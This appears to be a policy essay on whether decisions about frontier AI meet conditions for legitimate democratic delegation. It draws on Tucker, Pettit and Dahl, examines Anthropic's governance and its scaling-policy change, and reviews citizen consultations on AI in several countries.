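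Tucker's test requires little attention from ordinary citizens once an agency is running. They should be able to understand its objective in broad terms, and their representatives should watch its performance. The public's main role comes earlier, in the debate over whether to delegate at all. Britain skipped much of that debate. Gordon Brown, the new finance minister, announced the Bank of England's independence on May 6, 1997, five days after an election in which the idea had hardly come up, and Parliament passed the law the following year. Later governments of other parties have kept the arrangement, and Tucker, following Burke, gives some weight to whether an institution lasts. But this is less reassuring if the institution has survived because nobody was thinking about it.

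Emergencies put more strain on the arrangement. Tucker thinks that if an agency wants to use its powers in a way that neither legislators nor the public imagined, it should first try to consult elected politicians, even if the law doesn't require it. He notes that people associate the response to the Depression of the 1930s with President Franklin Roosevelt, but the response to the 2008 financial crisis with unelected officials such as Ben Bernanke, then head of the Federal Reserve. He thinks elected politicians should at least have explained to the public what these officials were doing in its name.

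### When silence means acceptance

When a central bank raises interest rates and hardly anybody complains, people may accept the decision, be unaware of it, or think complaining is useless. *Meanings of Silence in Democratic Theory and Practice* observes that theorists have read silence as anything from apathy to acquiescence to domination. Pettit offers a way to tell some of these apart.

Pettit (2004), in *Depoliticizing Democracy*, compares citizens to the editors of a newspaper. Elected politicians write the laws, and citizens should be able to reject or amend them. An editor can control what appears by intervening in an article directly, and writers may also censor themselves to avoid the editor's objections. An editor who reads an acceptable article and changes nothing still has control, because they would not have let a worse one through. Pettit calls this last kind "virtual control"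 and uses it to argue that citizens who do nothing may still be in control of their government.

An editor who was never shown an article has no control over it, and neither does one who would lose their job for changing a word. Similarly, citizens' silence counts as acceptance only if they could have found out about the decision and objected without serious hardship or danger, and if an objection had some prospect of success. Pettit (2024) describes popular control as something that can be active or on standby, but standby control is useful only if people can exercise it and doing so can have an effect.

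The difference can be put in numbers. Suppose that a person is equally likely to accept or to oppose a decision, and that opponents speak up with probability *s*. If the person says nothing, the probability that they accept it is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5(1-s)}=\frac{1}{2-s}$$

Silence raises the probability of acceptance from 50% to 91% if nine in ten opponents would hear about the decision and complain, but only to 51% if one in twenty would. If some of the people who did notice have challenged similar decisions and occasionally won, it is more reasonable to think that others could have done the same.

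Pettit gives another reason why people should be able to contest decisions. Elections encourage politicians to look for policies the public would support, but they are worse at stopping policies that benefit a majority at others' expense or that insiders have arranged in secret. The ten people who lost $1,200 each can't outvote the ninety who gained, but they might persuade a tribunal that the reform was unfair by standards the ninety also accept. Whoever hears their case must be independent of the people who made the decision.

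This gives a good deal of power to judges, ombudsmen and commissions, and Pettit would go further. He suggests that an independent commission should set guidelines for criminal sentences, because politicians gain votes by exploiting a single horrible crime. He cites the 1988 US presidential election, in which George Bush attacked Michael Dukakis over a crime a prisoner committed while on leave under a Massachusetts program. Pettit concedes that moving such decisions away from politicians is undemocratic if democracy means carrying out the people's collective will. But he thinks it means government guided by considerations that citizens recognize in common as relevant.

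Even someone who shares that ideal may worry that people will use the right to contest unequally. Complaints take time and often lawyers, so a large company will probably contest far more decisions than its customers will. Pettit would reduce the need for complaints by setting constitutional limits and making governments consult people before they decide. He suggests asking a random sample of citizens who have had time to study the question, so that officials don't hear only from their friends. This should help if officials take the consultation seriously.

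### Conditions for legitimate delegation

Schumpeter would probably reject some of the following conditions, since he wanted voters to leave a government alone between elections. Most of the other theorists could accept them as a minimum, though Tucker would add others and Pettit would insist most strongly on the right to contest decisions.

- **A lawful grant of power.** Someone whom citizens can vote out, usually a legislature, has given the decision-maker this particular power.
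- **A stated purpose.** The grant says what the power is for, clearly enough that an outsider could tell whether the decision-maker is failing.
- **Published reasons.** The decision-maker explains its decisions and releases enough information for people who follow the subject to check the explanation.
- **A way to contest.** People affected by a decision can challenge it before somebody independent, at a cost they can bear and with some prospect of winning.
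- **A way to reverse.** Elected representatives can change the decision, replace the decision-maker or take the power back, and can do it while that would still make a difference.

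## Does frontier AI meet the conditions for legitimate delegation?

Most of the important decisions about frontier AI don't meet the five conditions. Companies decide what to train and release without a grant of power from anyone voters can remove. They also choose which of their reasons to publish, and outsiders have few ways to challenge a decision before it takes effect. But private companies normally act without a grant, so many of these decisions may not need one. The exceptions are decisions that could severely and permanently harm people who had no part in them.

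### Who decides at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its prospectus describes who controls the company. The table draws on Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Who | What they control | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| The seven co-founders, through a company they own | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects three of the seven directors | They lose this vote once fewer than three of them have remained in that company for 90 days |
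| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election of the other four directors | Trustees serve renewable one-year terms, but the trustees themselves appoint new ones |
| Holders of ordinary shares | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote | The founders can outvote them |
| Amazon and Google, with 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock | No general vote | Their influence comes from contracts and not from their shares |

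None of these people got their power from the public. When Ben Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve, elected politicians had appointed him and set the Fed's goals, but the other trustees chose him to join Anthropic's trust in June 2026. His judgment may be just as good in the new job, but no elected official can refuse to reappoint him.

The trust may also be weaker than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders could overrule the trust with employees' support, and that it resembles a body for good governance more than one for AI safety.

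Meta has no comparable trust. Mark Zuckerberg holds shares with extra votes, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes, and these have long given him a majority of the vote. He can so elect Meta's whole board, while Anthropic's founders can elect only three of seven directors. Power is more divided at Anthropic, but citizens have none at either company.

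Investors have fought such arrangements for years, and Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Giving every share an equal vote would do little for democratic legitimacy, though, because votes would still depend on how much money people had invested, and most people at risk from a model own no shares in its developer. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues more broadly that good internal procedures can make a company less arbitrary but can't supply public authorization. *Public Conception of Political Authority* similarly ties authority to acting "in our name" and not merely "for us". The public never authorized the trustees to act in its name, although they may do a great deal for it.

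### Why companies usually need no permission

A defender of the companies could accept all this and ask why it matters, since nobody elects a bakery's board either. A bakery needs no grant of power because customers can shop elsewhere and a court can order it to pay damages if its bread poisons somebody.

Neither safeguard works well against enormous harm to outsiders. People who never bought the product can't protect themselves by shopping elsewhere, and a company can't pay for more damage than it has money to cover. If a release has a probability *p* of causing damage *H*, and the company's assets are *A*, the most it can expect to pay is

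$$p\times\min(H,A)$$

Suppose a release would earn a company $10 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but if the company has only $500 billion to pay with, its expected liability is $5 billion. It therefore expects to profit from a release that is a terrible bet for everyone else. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is one reason governments require advance permission for products such as nuclear power stations.

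The argument applies only to models that could cause harm on that scale. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise finds that corporate projects face serious legitimacy problems only "after a certain stage of development", when a private actor makes decisions that could affect all of humanity. Before that stage, the comparison with a bakery is reasonable. But it is mostly the companies themselves that judge whether they have reached it.

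One could also argue that elected representatives have already given developers permission to decide what to release. California's legislature passed a ban on releases that posed an unreasonable risk, and after the governor vetoed it, legislators passed a law that left the decision to developers. In a representative government, that deserves some weight. But declining to forbid something is weak authorization, since it doesn't settle what the power is for or when the state would take it back. Congress hasn't passed even a comparable law.

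### A promise the company could withdraw

When a legislature delegates a power, it can state what the power is for and hold officials to that purpose, whereas AI companies set their own purposes and can change them. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026.

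Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some protections might be impossible for a single company. As an example of such a protection, it cited security against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report found was "currently not possible". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mainly argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

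This argument can be correct. Imagine that a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and each of four rivals has a 3% chance. If the risks are independent, the total risk is

$$1-0.99\times 0.97^4\approx 12.4\%$$

A pause by the careful developer lowers the total risk to 11.5%. But perhaps the rivals relied on its safety research or felt pressure to match its standards. If its absence raised each rival's risk from 3% to 3.3%, the total would be 12.6%, and the pause would have made the world slightly more dangerous.

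So the answer depends on a guess about how rivals would behave. Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's guess, and the company had a commercial interest in its conclusion. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that Anthropic also made the change without consulting affected people, safety researchers or governments.

A board member defended Anthropic's new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Odysseus stayed tied to the mast because his crew refused to release him, but Anthropic made its own commitments and could change them. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders believe that the company broke its commitments, and some call any laboratory's safety commitments worthless. Tucker's case for independent central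 banks rests on the same difficulty of making a promise believable.

The new policy commits Anthropic to publishing goals and grading its own progress, and to some stricter measures if it is confident that rivals are taking them too. Anthropic also writes that third parties should probably judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough, which amounts to admitting that the company shouldn't be the final judge of its own models.

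### Models that outsiders can't see

The philosopher Seth Lazar offers a standard for how much the public needs to know. *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* argues that new power over other people must generally meet standards of procedural legitimacy and proper authority, and that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine whether it does. Lazar writes about power exercised through computer systems that are secret or hard to understand, but the standard applies just as well to the people who decide what to do with those systems.

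Lazar's standard suits a public that pays little attention, because it requires only that people be able to check. Most citizens could leave the checking to journalists, academics and campaign groups, if these groups had enough information.

Unreleased models often don't meet the conditions for legitimate delegation. A model can be dangerous before its release because someone could steal it or it could sabotage the company's own research. Anthropic promises risk reports every three to six months. These must cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, but they cover other internal models only if Anthropic determines that those models could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Outsiders therefore depend on the company to decide which of these other models to tell them about.

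Anthropic's policy also provides for outside experts to review some reports with few or no redactions and to publish their conclusions. This is better than simply asking for trust, but Anthropic chooses the experts, and when it published the policy, none of its models yet required a review.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model helps design a weapon could itself help someone build one. The nuclear scholar Sterre van Buuren accepts that secrecy can be compatible with democracy if the information eventually comes out and people can discuss what officials are keeping secret. Nuclear secrecy has rarely met that standard. Van Buuren's *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025) reports that US nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to become public, and that officials have used secrecy to hide accidents and costs.

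To limit such abuse, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that governments keep registers of the decisions that frontier systems affect. Officials could classify a record's contents but not its existence. A similar rule could require laboratories to disclose that they have an internal model above a certain capability, while only a regulator would see the test results.

Even well-informed critics would need an institution that could act on their objections. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds that no institution can compel a laboratory to change, delay or withdraw a release. This finding overlooks the European Commission's power over the EU market, but that power is of little use to someone who objects to a model that a Californian company uses only internally.

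### When nobody can undo the decision

Elections and lawsuits mostly let people correct a decision after it has gone wrong. Whether they can correct the release of a model depends partly on how the company releases it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can turn it off. In July 2024, Meta published Llama 3.1's weights, the numbers that make the model work, so that anyone could download and run it. Meta couldn't have recalled the downloaded copies even if the model had turned out to be dangerous.

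The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that irreversible decisions call for extra caution, using the example of building on natural land. The same reasoning works for a model. Suppose a release is worth 10 if the model is safe, which is 95% likely, and does permanent harm worth 150 if it isn't. The expected value of releasing it now is

$$0.95\times 10-0.05\times 150=2$$

If the company waits a year, it loses 1 unit of benefit but learns whether the model is safe, and releases it only if it is. Waiting is worth 0.95 × 9, or 8.55, which is much more than an immediate release is worth, though that also has a positive expected value. If the company could withdraw the model in time to limit the harm to 10, releasing it now would be worth 9, which is better than waiting.

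The example assumes that a year of testing would settle the question, which it may not. Delay can also do permanent harm, for instance to patients who die before an AI-designed treatment exists. So irreversibility isn't always a reason to wait. But the public has to give any authorization before an irreversible decision is made, because authorizing it afterwards may be useless.

In the worst case, nobody will be able to judge the decision. Van Buuren observes that a nuclear war would probably destroy the elections and courts through which citizens might hold leaders to account. An AI catastrophe on that scale would probably do the same. The people who took the gamble would suffer too, which gives them a reason to be careful, but they would also gain far more than most people if it succeeded.

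### Dahl on nuclear guardians

The closest earlier debate was about nuclear weapons. In 1953 the political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that democratic politics did "not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016). His 1985 book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* examines "guardianship", the idea that a small group with superior knowledge and virtue should govern because ordinary people aren't competent to.

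In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture adapted from the book, Dahl (1985) accepts that nuclear strategy requires technical knowledge that most people will never have. But it also requires moral judgments, such as whether to threaten cities to prevent a war, and missile experts have no special ability to make them. Dahl thought their work might even dull their moral sense.

Risk makes the problem worse. Dahl compares two strategies. One has a good chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if war came, nearly all Americans would die. The other is less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill about a quarter of them. Putting numbers on this, suppose the chance of war is 10% under the first strategy and 40% under the second:

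$$0.10\times 100\%=0.40\times 25\%=10\%$$

Expected deaths are the same, so the choice depends on how much worse it is to lose everyone than to lose a quarter. Physics cannot answer that question. The same difficulty arises in deciding whether to release a model quickly for its medical benefits or hold it back to avoid a small chance of disaster.

Dahl also doubted the experts' practical judgment. Critics predicted that if American planners put several warheads on each missile, the Soviet Union would do the same and make arms control harder. The planners went ahead, and the prediction came true. As late as 1982, the US air defense warning center lacked a reliable emergency power supply.

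These examples show that experts make mistakes, but not that the public would make fewer. Dahl replied that people learn from governing themselves, including from their errors, which is a good reply on most subjects but fails if an error kills everyone.

Dahl's distinction between delegating authority and alienating it better supports his conclusion. People who delegate authority can take it back, while people who alienate it to guardians can recover it only through revolution. If an AI company's decision permanently changes everyone's prospects, people have lost control over that decision as completely as if they had given it up, even though nobody at the company has asked to rule the country.

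### Speed and rivalry

Even with nuclear weapons, the need for speed justifies concentrated power over only some decisions. Van Buuren's analysis of these weapons is a useful test of the view, held by some people, that a few must make the decisions about frontier AI because there isn't time for anything else. A president who sees incoming missiles may have only minutes to respond, and all nuclear-armed states for which information is available leave the decision to the executive. But a decision to strike first is usually less urgent. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide on a first strike if the Soviet Union attacked Europe.

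Frontier AI has emergencies too. If someone is stealing a model or using it to attack hospitals, the company needs to act immediately and cannot wait for a public hearing. Decisions to start something are less urgent. Training a frontier model, for example, generally takes months, which is long enough for officials to examine the plans.

Competition is usually what makes a release urgent, and competition between countries is the more serious kind. If the United States spent a year debating each model, China might take the lead, and Americans would then have even less control over the technology. This is a strong reason to make decisions quickly. But a government could also act quickly if it passed a law in advance that set limits and named an official who had to decide on each release within, say, 30 days, so the need for speed doesn't justify leaving the limits to the companies.

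### The case against "democratizing" AI

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, makes five objections:

- Much of AI doesn't raise a demand for democratic legitimacy in the first place.
- Wider participation would duplicate what existing institutions already do.
- It takes a lot of time and money, which leads to injustice.
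- It would create moral problems and blind spots of its own.
- It is the wrong remedy for the injustices that led people to call for it.

The objection about resources is powerful. If all 270 million or so American adults spent one hour considering each of 20 releases a year, that would take 5.4 billion hours, equal to about 2.7 million full-time jobs. In practice, people with spare time would take part and others wouldn't, so a process meant to include everyone could give more influence to those who already have it.

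The first objection is convincing for a program that recommends films, but much less so for a model that could help someone cause a pandemic. The second depends on whether existing institutions have the power to regulate AI. A drug regulator can already review medical AI, but no American agency has clear authority to stop a company from training a frontier model.

In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to skeptics in general, arguing that eight common objections rest on misconceptions. Whether or not they are right, Himmelreich wants to improve the democratic quality of the agencies and executives that carry out collective decisions, not to defend rule by companies. The five conditions require much the same improvement. His objections are strong reasons not to hold a public vote on every model, but they barely apply to a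 law that says who may approve a model.

### People outside the deciding country

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, but American companies and officials make many of the decisions about frontier AI. The all-affected principle would give everyone else a say, because it holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to take part in it.

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that applying this principle is circular, because we can't know who is affected until we know the decision, and the decision depends on who votes. Suppose a company plans to release a model only in the United States, so only Americans get a vote. If they vote to release it worldwide, the decision affects Brazilians who had no say. Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which on most subjects is nearly everyone on earth.

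*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's version is the only coherent one, but objects that it can no longer serve its original purpose of drawing boundaries between electorates. It also asks why people with very different stakes should have an equal say. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* objects that supporters haven't adequately explained what is wrong with being affected. For example, a shop that loses customers to a better one has suffered a loss, but nobody owed it a vote.

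A narrower alternative, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to people a decision coerces. Van Buuren argues that nuclear weapons fail this test too, because they threaten people everywhere with force. AI companies don't threaten anyone when they release a model, so on this principle foreigners have a weaker claim to a say over AI than over nuclear weapons. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) concludes that neither principle fits every case, which seems right.

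The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal apply these questions to AI in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They argue that AI should be under democratic control because it affects everyone, but that who should have a say depends on why we value democracy. A treaty that kept foreigners safe might be enough if the purpose of democracy is to protect people's interests, but not if it is to let people make the rules they live under.

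Erman and Furendal (2024) also reject the idea that only good outcomes matter, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* that a focus on results can overlook the procedures that make governance legitimate. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, they argue that technology companies may improve transparency and accountability but currently lack the right kind of authority to make global governance democratic.

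A worldwide vote on AI is infeasible, but foreigners can have some influence through their governments, which can restrict which models companies sell in their countries and negotiate limits on the most dangerous ones. This gives people in the European Union much more influence than people in a small country with little bargaining power, even though a catastrophe could harm both.

### Which decisions can be left to others

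The table applies the five conditions to different types of decision. It gives most weight to whether a decision could severely harm outsiders and whether anyone could undo it.

| Decision | Who may make it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing or updating a hosted model with no new dangerous abilities | The company, now | Customers can leave, and the company can withdraw the model |
| Pausing development, or withdrawing a model in an emergency | The company or an official, now | Speed matters, and someone can usually reverse the decision later |
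| Choosing safety tests, within goals set by law | A regulator, now | This is mostly a technical matter, and legislators can check the results |
| Setting how much risk of mass death is acceptable | A legislature, by express authorization | It is a moral choice about other people's lives |
| Publishing the weights of a model that could substantially help someone build a weapon of mass destruction | Only someone with express authorization | Nobody can recall the copies |
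| Handing large-scale AI research over to AI systems | Only someone with express authorization | Capabilities could change quickly before outsiders knew about it |
| Releasing a hosted frontier model whose dangers remain uncertain | In dispute | Testing may not settle the question, and delay has costs |
| Choosing a model's values | In dispute | Users can switch models, but a few companies could influence billions of people |
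| Setting the overall pace of development | In dispute | No single country or company controls it |

A legislature could give express authorization without voting on each model. It could set the limits and let a regulator apply them, provided it could later change the limits or replace the regulator. But the legislators would need to know what they were authorizing. A little-noticed clause in a long budget bill would be lawful, though it would hardly satisfy Tucker's requirement of wide public debate before any delegation.

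Releases with uncertain dangers may be the hardest to classify. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but the tests aren't good enough to show that the risk is high. More powerful models are available before longer laboratory studies finish. Whether a model is released then depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. The model stays unreleased if the developer must prove that it is safe, but is released if a regulator must prove that it is dangerous. A legislature could choose between those rules without understanding the biology.

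## What have governments and civic groups learned by asking citizens about AI?

Legislators deciding how much risk is acceptable could start by asking the public. Governments and civic groups have asked people about AI in two main ways. Open consultations take comments from anyone who sends them, and mostly reach people who already follow the subject. Other exercises reach a wider group by inviting people by lottery, then brief them and give them time to talk, which often changes their opinions. Very few exercises of either kind have dealt with frontier AI, and their effect on government decisions has been small or hard to trace.

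### Open calls in three countries

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares how the United States, Colombia and Australia asked the public for comments on AI. The American request was about frontier AI. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, asked about the risks and benefits of letting developers publish the weights of powerful models. It published the request, which had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, in the government's official journal, and its head announced it at Washington think tanks.

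Colombia's science ministry asked for comments on a draft AI roadmap through an online form that stayed open for just over a week. It announced the call on its website and social media without attaching the draft, and one respondent had trouble finding the document.

Australia's industry department published a discussion paper on responsible AI in June 2023 and took comments for two months. It also held an online town hall with 345 participants and eleven smaller meetings with 204 in total.

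| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 326 | 73 | 510, of which 447 are public |
| Replies per million people | About 1 | About 1.4 | About 19 |
| Individuals | 74% | 1% | 36% |
| Firms | 9% | 25% | 24% |
| Universities and research groups | 8% | 58% | 15% |
| Non-profit groups | 5% | 4% | 15% |

Colombia's shares are not quite comparable with the others, because respondents there gave the sector they worked in on the form. A professor writing privately would count as academia in Colombia but as an individual in the other two countries.

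Officials did little with the replies in two of the three cases. Six days before the NTIA's comment deadline, the agency's head said in a speech that it had "listened to concerns". The agency's report that July recommended monitoring open weights instead of restricting them, but did not explain how the comments had affected this recommendation. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the form closed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had analyzed the comments carefully and used the relevant ones, but the final version kept the draft's structure and content and marked no changes.

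In January 2024, the Australian government published a response that set out what people had told it and what it planned to do. It set up a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards, and answered specific suggestions from the software company Salesforce, an insurers' association and an anonymous individual.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was responsive. That seems too harsh on Australia, which at least let people trace a suggestion to a decision. The low number of comments is also a weak complaint by itself, because one engineer who spots a mistake in a draft may help more than a thousand people who send the same letter. The stronger complaint is that Americans and Colombians can't tell whether officials rejected their comments for good reasons or never read them.

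### Why organized groups reply first

Writing a good comment takes time, and only some people have enough at stake to do it. If a comment raises the chance of a favorable rule by one in a thousand, a company that would gain $50 million from the rule can expect $50,000 from commenting, which easily pays for a few days of a lawyer's time. A resident who would gain $100 from the opposite rule can expect ten cents. Together, 100 million such residents would have $10 billion at stake, 200 times as much as the company. But none of them would have a financial reason to write, which is the imbalance Mancur Olson described.

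Organized groups also find out first. A trade association pays somebody to read official notices, while most people don't know that such notices exist.

Individuals sent 241 of the American replies, or three-quarters, but people who answer a technical notice about model weights are rarely typical members of the public. Aaronson and Moreno describe the respondents as insiders with a stake in the dispute over open models, and found that the anonymous ones strongly favored openness. Treating the individuals' replies as a sample of public opinion would have badly misled officials.

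California is trying to combine an open call with a more representative group. In May 2026, the state invited all residents to give their views on AI through its online platform, Engaged California, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026). The questions concern AI's effects on work and the economy and what the state should do about them. Digital Watch's *California expands digital democracy platform for AI policy debate* (2026) describes a second phase, planned for later in the year, in which a smaller representative group would discuss the subject live. A bill would make the platform permanent, according to a California Legislature analysis. A permanent platform would help more people hear about calls for their views, but those with spare time and strong views would still be the most likely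 to answer.

### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that writes recommendations. For example, the AI center at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, ran one with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes each step.

The Swiss statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. The organizers mailed each one a short questionnaire about AI and an invitation to take part. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. A computer then drew 40 of them in a lottery weighted so that the group would closely resemble the population in age, sex, education, canton and political leaning.

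The 40 members met over two weekends. On the first day they agreed on rules for discussion, heard an introduction to AI from an EPFL professor and questioned two members of parliament. On the second day they heard more experts and drew up eight groups of issues. On the third day they cut these to five and set objectives for each. On the fourth day they wrote their proposals, edited the text on a large screen and voted on the final wording.

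The lottery corrected some of the differences between volunteers and everybody else. People with a university-level education made up 44% of those who answered the questionnaire, 49% of the volunteers and 38% of the final group. People on the political right made up 11% of those who answered, 7% of the volunteers and 8% of the final group.

But a lottery can correct only the differences that the organizers include in it. If 30% of a population worries a lot about AI, and worried people are twice as likely to volunteer, their share of the volunteers is

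$$\frac{0.3\times 2}{0.3\times 2+0.7\times 1}\approx 0.46$$

Balancing the group by age and sex would barely change this. The Swiss organizers had asked everyone about their views on AI and could have balanced the group on those too, but they did not list them among their criteria. They also suspected that the technical subject had discouraged some people from answering the letter.

The assembly produced 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. In one proposal, members asked for secure funding for AI research and named EPFL, whose AI center had organized and partly paid for the assembly and supplied its main expert. Members may well have thought of this themselves, since 57% of those who answered the original questionnaire already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, while 10% trusted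 technology companies. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 in an exit survey, but the proposal would have been more credible if the organizer had not stood to gain from it.

### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll recruits people in a similar way but usually produces survey results instead of recommendations. Participants answer a questionnaire, read a briefing with arguments on each side, discuss the options in small groups, question experts and then answer the same questionnaire again. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes three such polls on an online platform from Stanford University. The platform's software moderates many groups at once, typically of 5 to 12 people each, and participants write and rank the questions for the experts.

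The result is the difference between the two sets of answers. But opinions can also change because of something in the news, or because answering a questionnaire makes people think. A control group of similar people, who answer both times without taking part in the discussion, helps to separate these causes. If support for a policy moves from *P*₀ to *P*₁ among participants and from *C*₀ to *C*₁ in the control group, the effect of taking part is

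$$(P_1-P_0)-(C_1-C_0)$$

If support rises from 50% to 60% among participants and from 50% to 56% in the control group, taking part accounts for only four of the ten points. The control group works best if organizers assign people to it at random, because volunteers may be more open to changing their minds than people who refuse to take part.

Even polls with a control group can be too small to detect modest changes in opinion. In October 2025, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss Colorado's law on AI in decisions such as hiring and housing. The control groups had 273 and 67 people. If about half of each group supports a policy afterwards, the margin of error on the difference between the participants and the control group is roughly 9 points nationally and 18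 points in Colorado. Using each person's earlier answers narrows these margins, but a five-point change among the Coloradans would still be hard to tell from chance.

### Belgium's panel and its critics

Belgium ran the best-documented government exercise in consulting citizens about AI while it held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council in 2024. The presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) reports that the foreign ministry invited 16,200 people by lottery, and 1,170 enrolled. The ministry chose 60, giving extra places to young people and people who were less well off. They met on three weekends between February and April. Each person who stayed to the end received €320, the organizers arranged child care and hotel rooms, and only three people dropped out.

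The ministry asked how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what European governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. The panel answered with nine key messages. Its members wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and they called for much more public information about the technology. They warned that a few mostly non-European companies had the power to decide how AI develops, and that such monopolies could endanger democracy.

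The organizers had asked for a broad vision instead of recommendations because they feared that technical advice would soon be out of date. The result was hard to ignore openly but also hard to act on. The panel was meant to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, which governments adopted in June 2024, but its text was so general that its influence is hard to trace. It also came too late for the AI Act, which negotiators had settled in December 2023, eleven weeks before the panel's first weekend. In its press release *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU admitted that some gap remained between citizens' concerns and the content of the Act.

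Petit and Oleart (2026), who observed the panel in person, go much further in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, arguing that the panel gave an appearance of public support to policies that large technology companies had helped to shape. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consultancies and business, and none of the critical ones came from trade unions or digital-rights groups. The reading list included books by the president of Microsoft and the head of its AI division. When a participant asked why nobody had mentioned Israel's use of AI in war, a moderator cut in and turned to somebody else.

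These are serious faults, and the choice of experts is the worst, because people new to a subject depend heavily on whoever explains it. But the charge that the panel endorsed existing policy is only partly convincing. Petit and Oleart write that its economic ideas were mostly about attracting private investment and keeping taxes low. In its text, the panel also suggested a tax on robots, asked whether the current economic model is viable and called monopolies unsustainable.

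The panel ended by asking politicians to follow up its work, and its members were surprised at how little interest the Belgian media had shown. Low salience affects these exercises too, because a government loses very little by ignoring a panel that the press ignores.

### A poll in Taiwan and a county assembly in Washington

Taiwan's digital ministry held an online deliberative poll with Stanford and a Taiwanese university on the afternoon of March 23, 2024. Participants discussed how large platforms should use AI against false information, and whether to rely on the platforms' own rules or on government supervision (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*). The government sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, and 447 people took part in the poll's two sessions.

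The respondents were far from typical. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reports in *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* that 88% had been to college, and that 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with 54% of Taiwan's workforce. The ministry weighted the answers by age, sex and region, which would not have corrected for differences in education or computer and internet use at work.

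Of the exercises that chose participants by lottery, Taiwan's has the strongest claim to have been acted on. In April the ministry met international technology companies, which responded positively to the idea of submitting their language models to its new evaluation center. The ministry also linked the poll to an anti-fraud bill that would make platforms disclose when an advertisement uses a deepfake of a person. About 90% of participants had supported labels on AI-generated content. The ministry says the bill is in line with public expectations, but that isn't evidence that the poll caused it, since deepfake fraud was reason enough to act.

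Snohomish County, north of Seattle, asked residents the narrower question of how their own local government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends and together spent more than 1,000 hours on the subject. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. A county can act on this kind of advice more easily than the EU can act on a vision for the continent, because it controls its own offices and staff. County officials were due to discuss the results in public with the organizers and an assembly member in November 2026.

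### What changed people's minds

Opinion in Taiwan changed most on a policy that had sounded easy to support. The ministry published the share who agreed after the discussion and the change in percentage points, so readers can calculate the earlier shares.

| Statement | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive effect on daily life | 67.2% | 76.5% | +9.3 |
| AI has a negative effect on daily life | 16.1% | 34.9% | +18.8 |
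| Platforms should make users label AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% | −2.5 |
| Government should heavily fine platforms that misuse AI | 89.9% | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| Government should suspend AI systems that break the standards | 90.4% | 83.5% | −6.9 |
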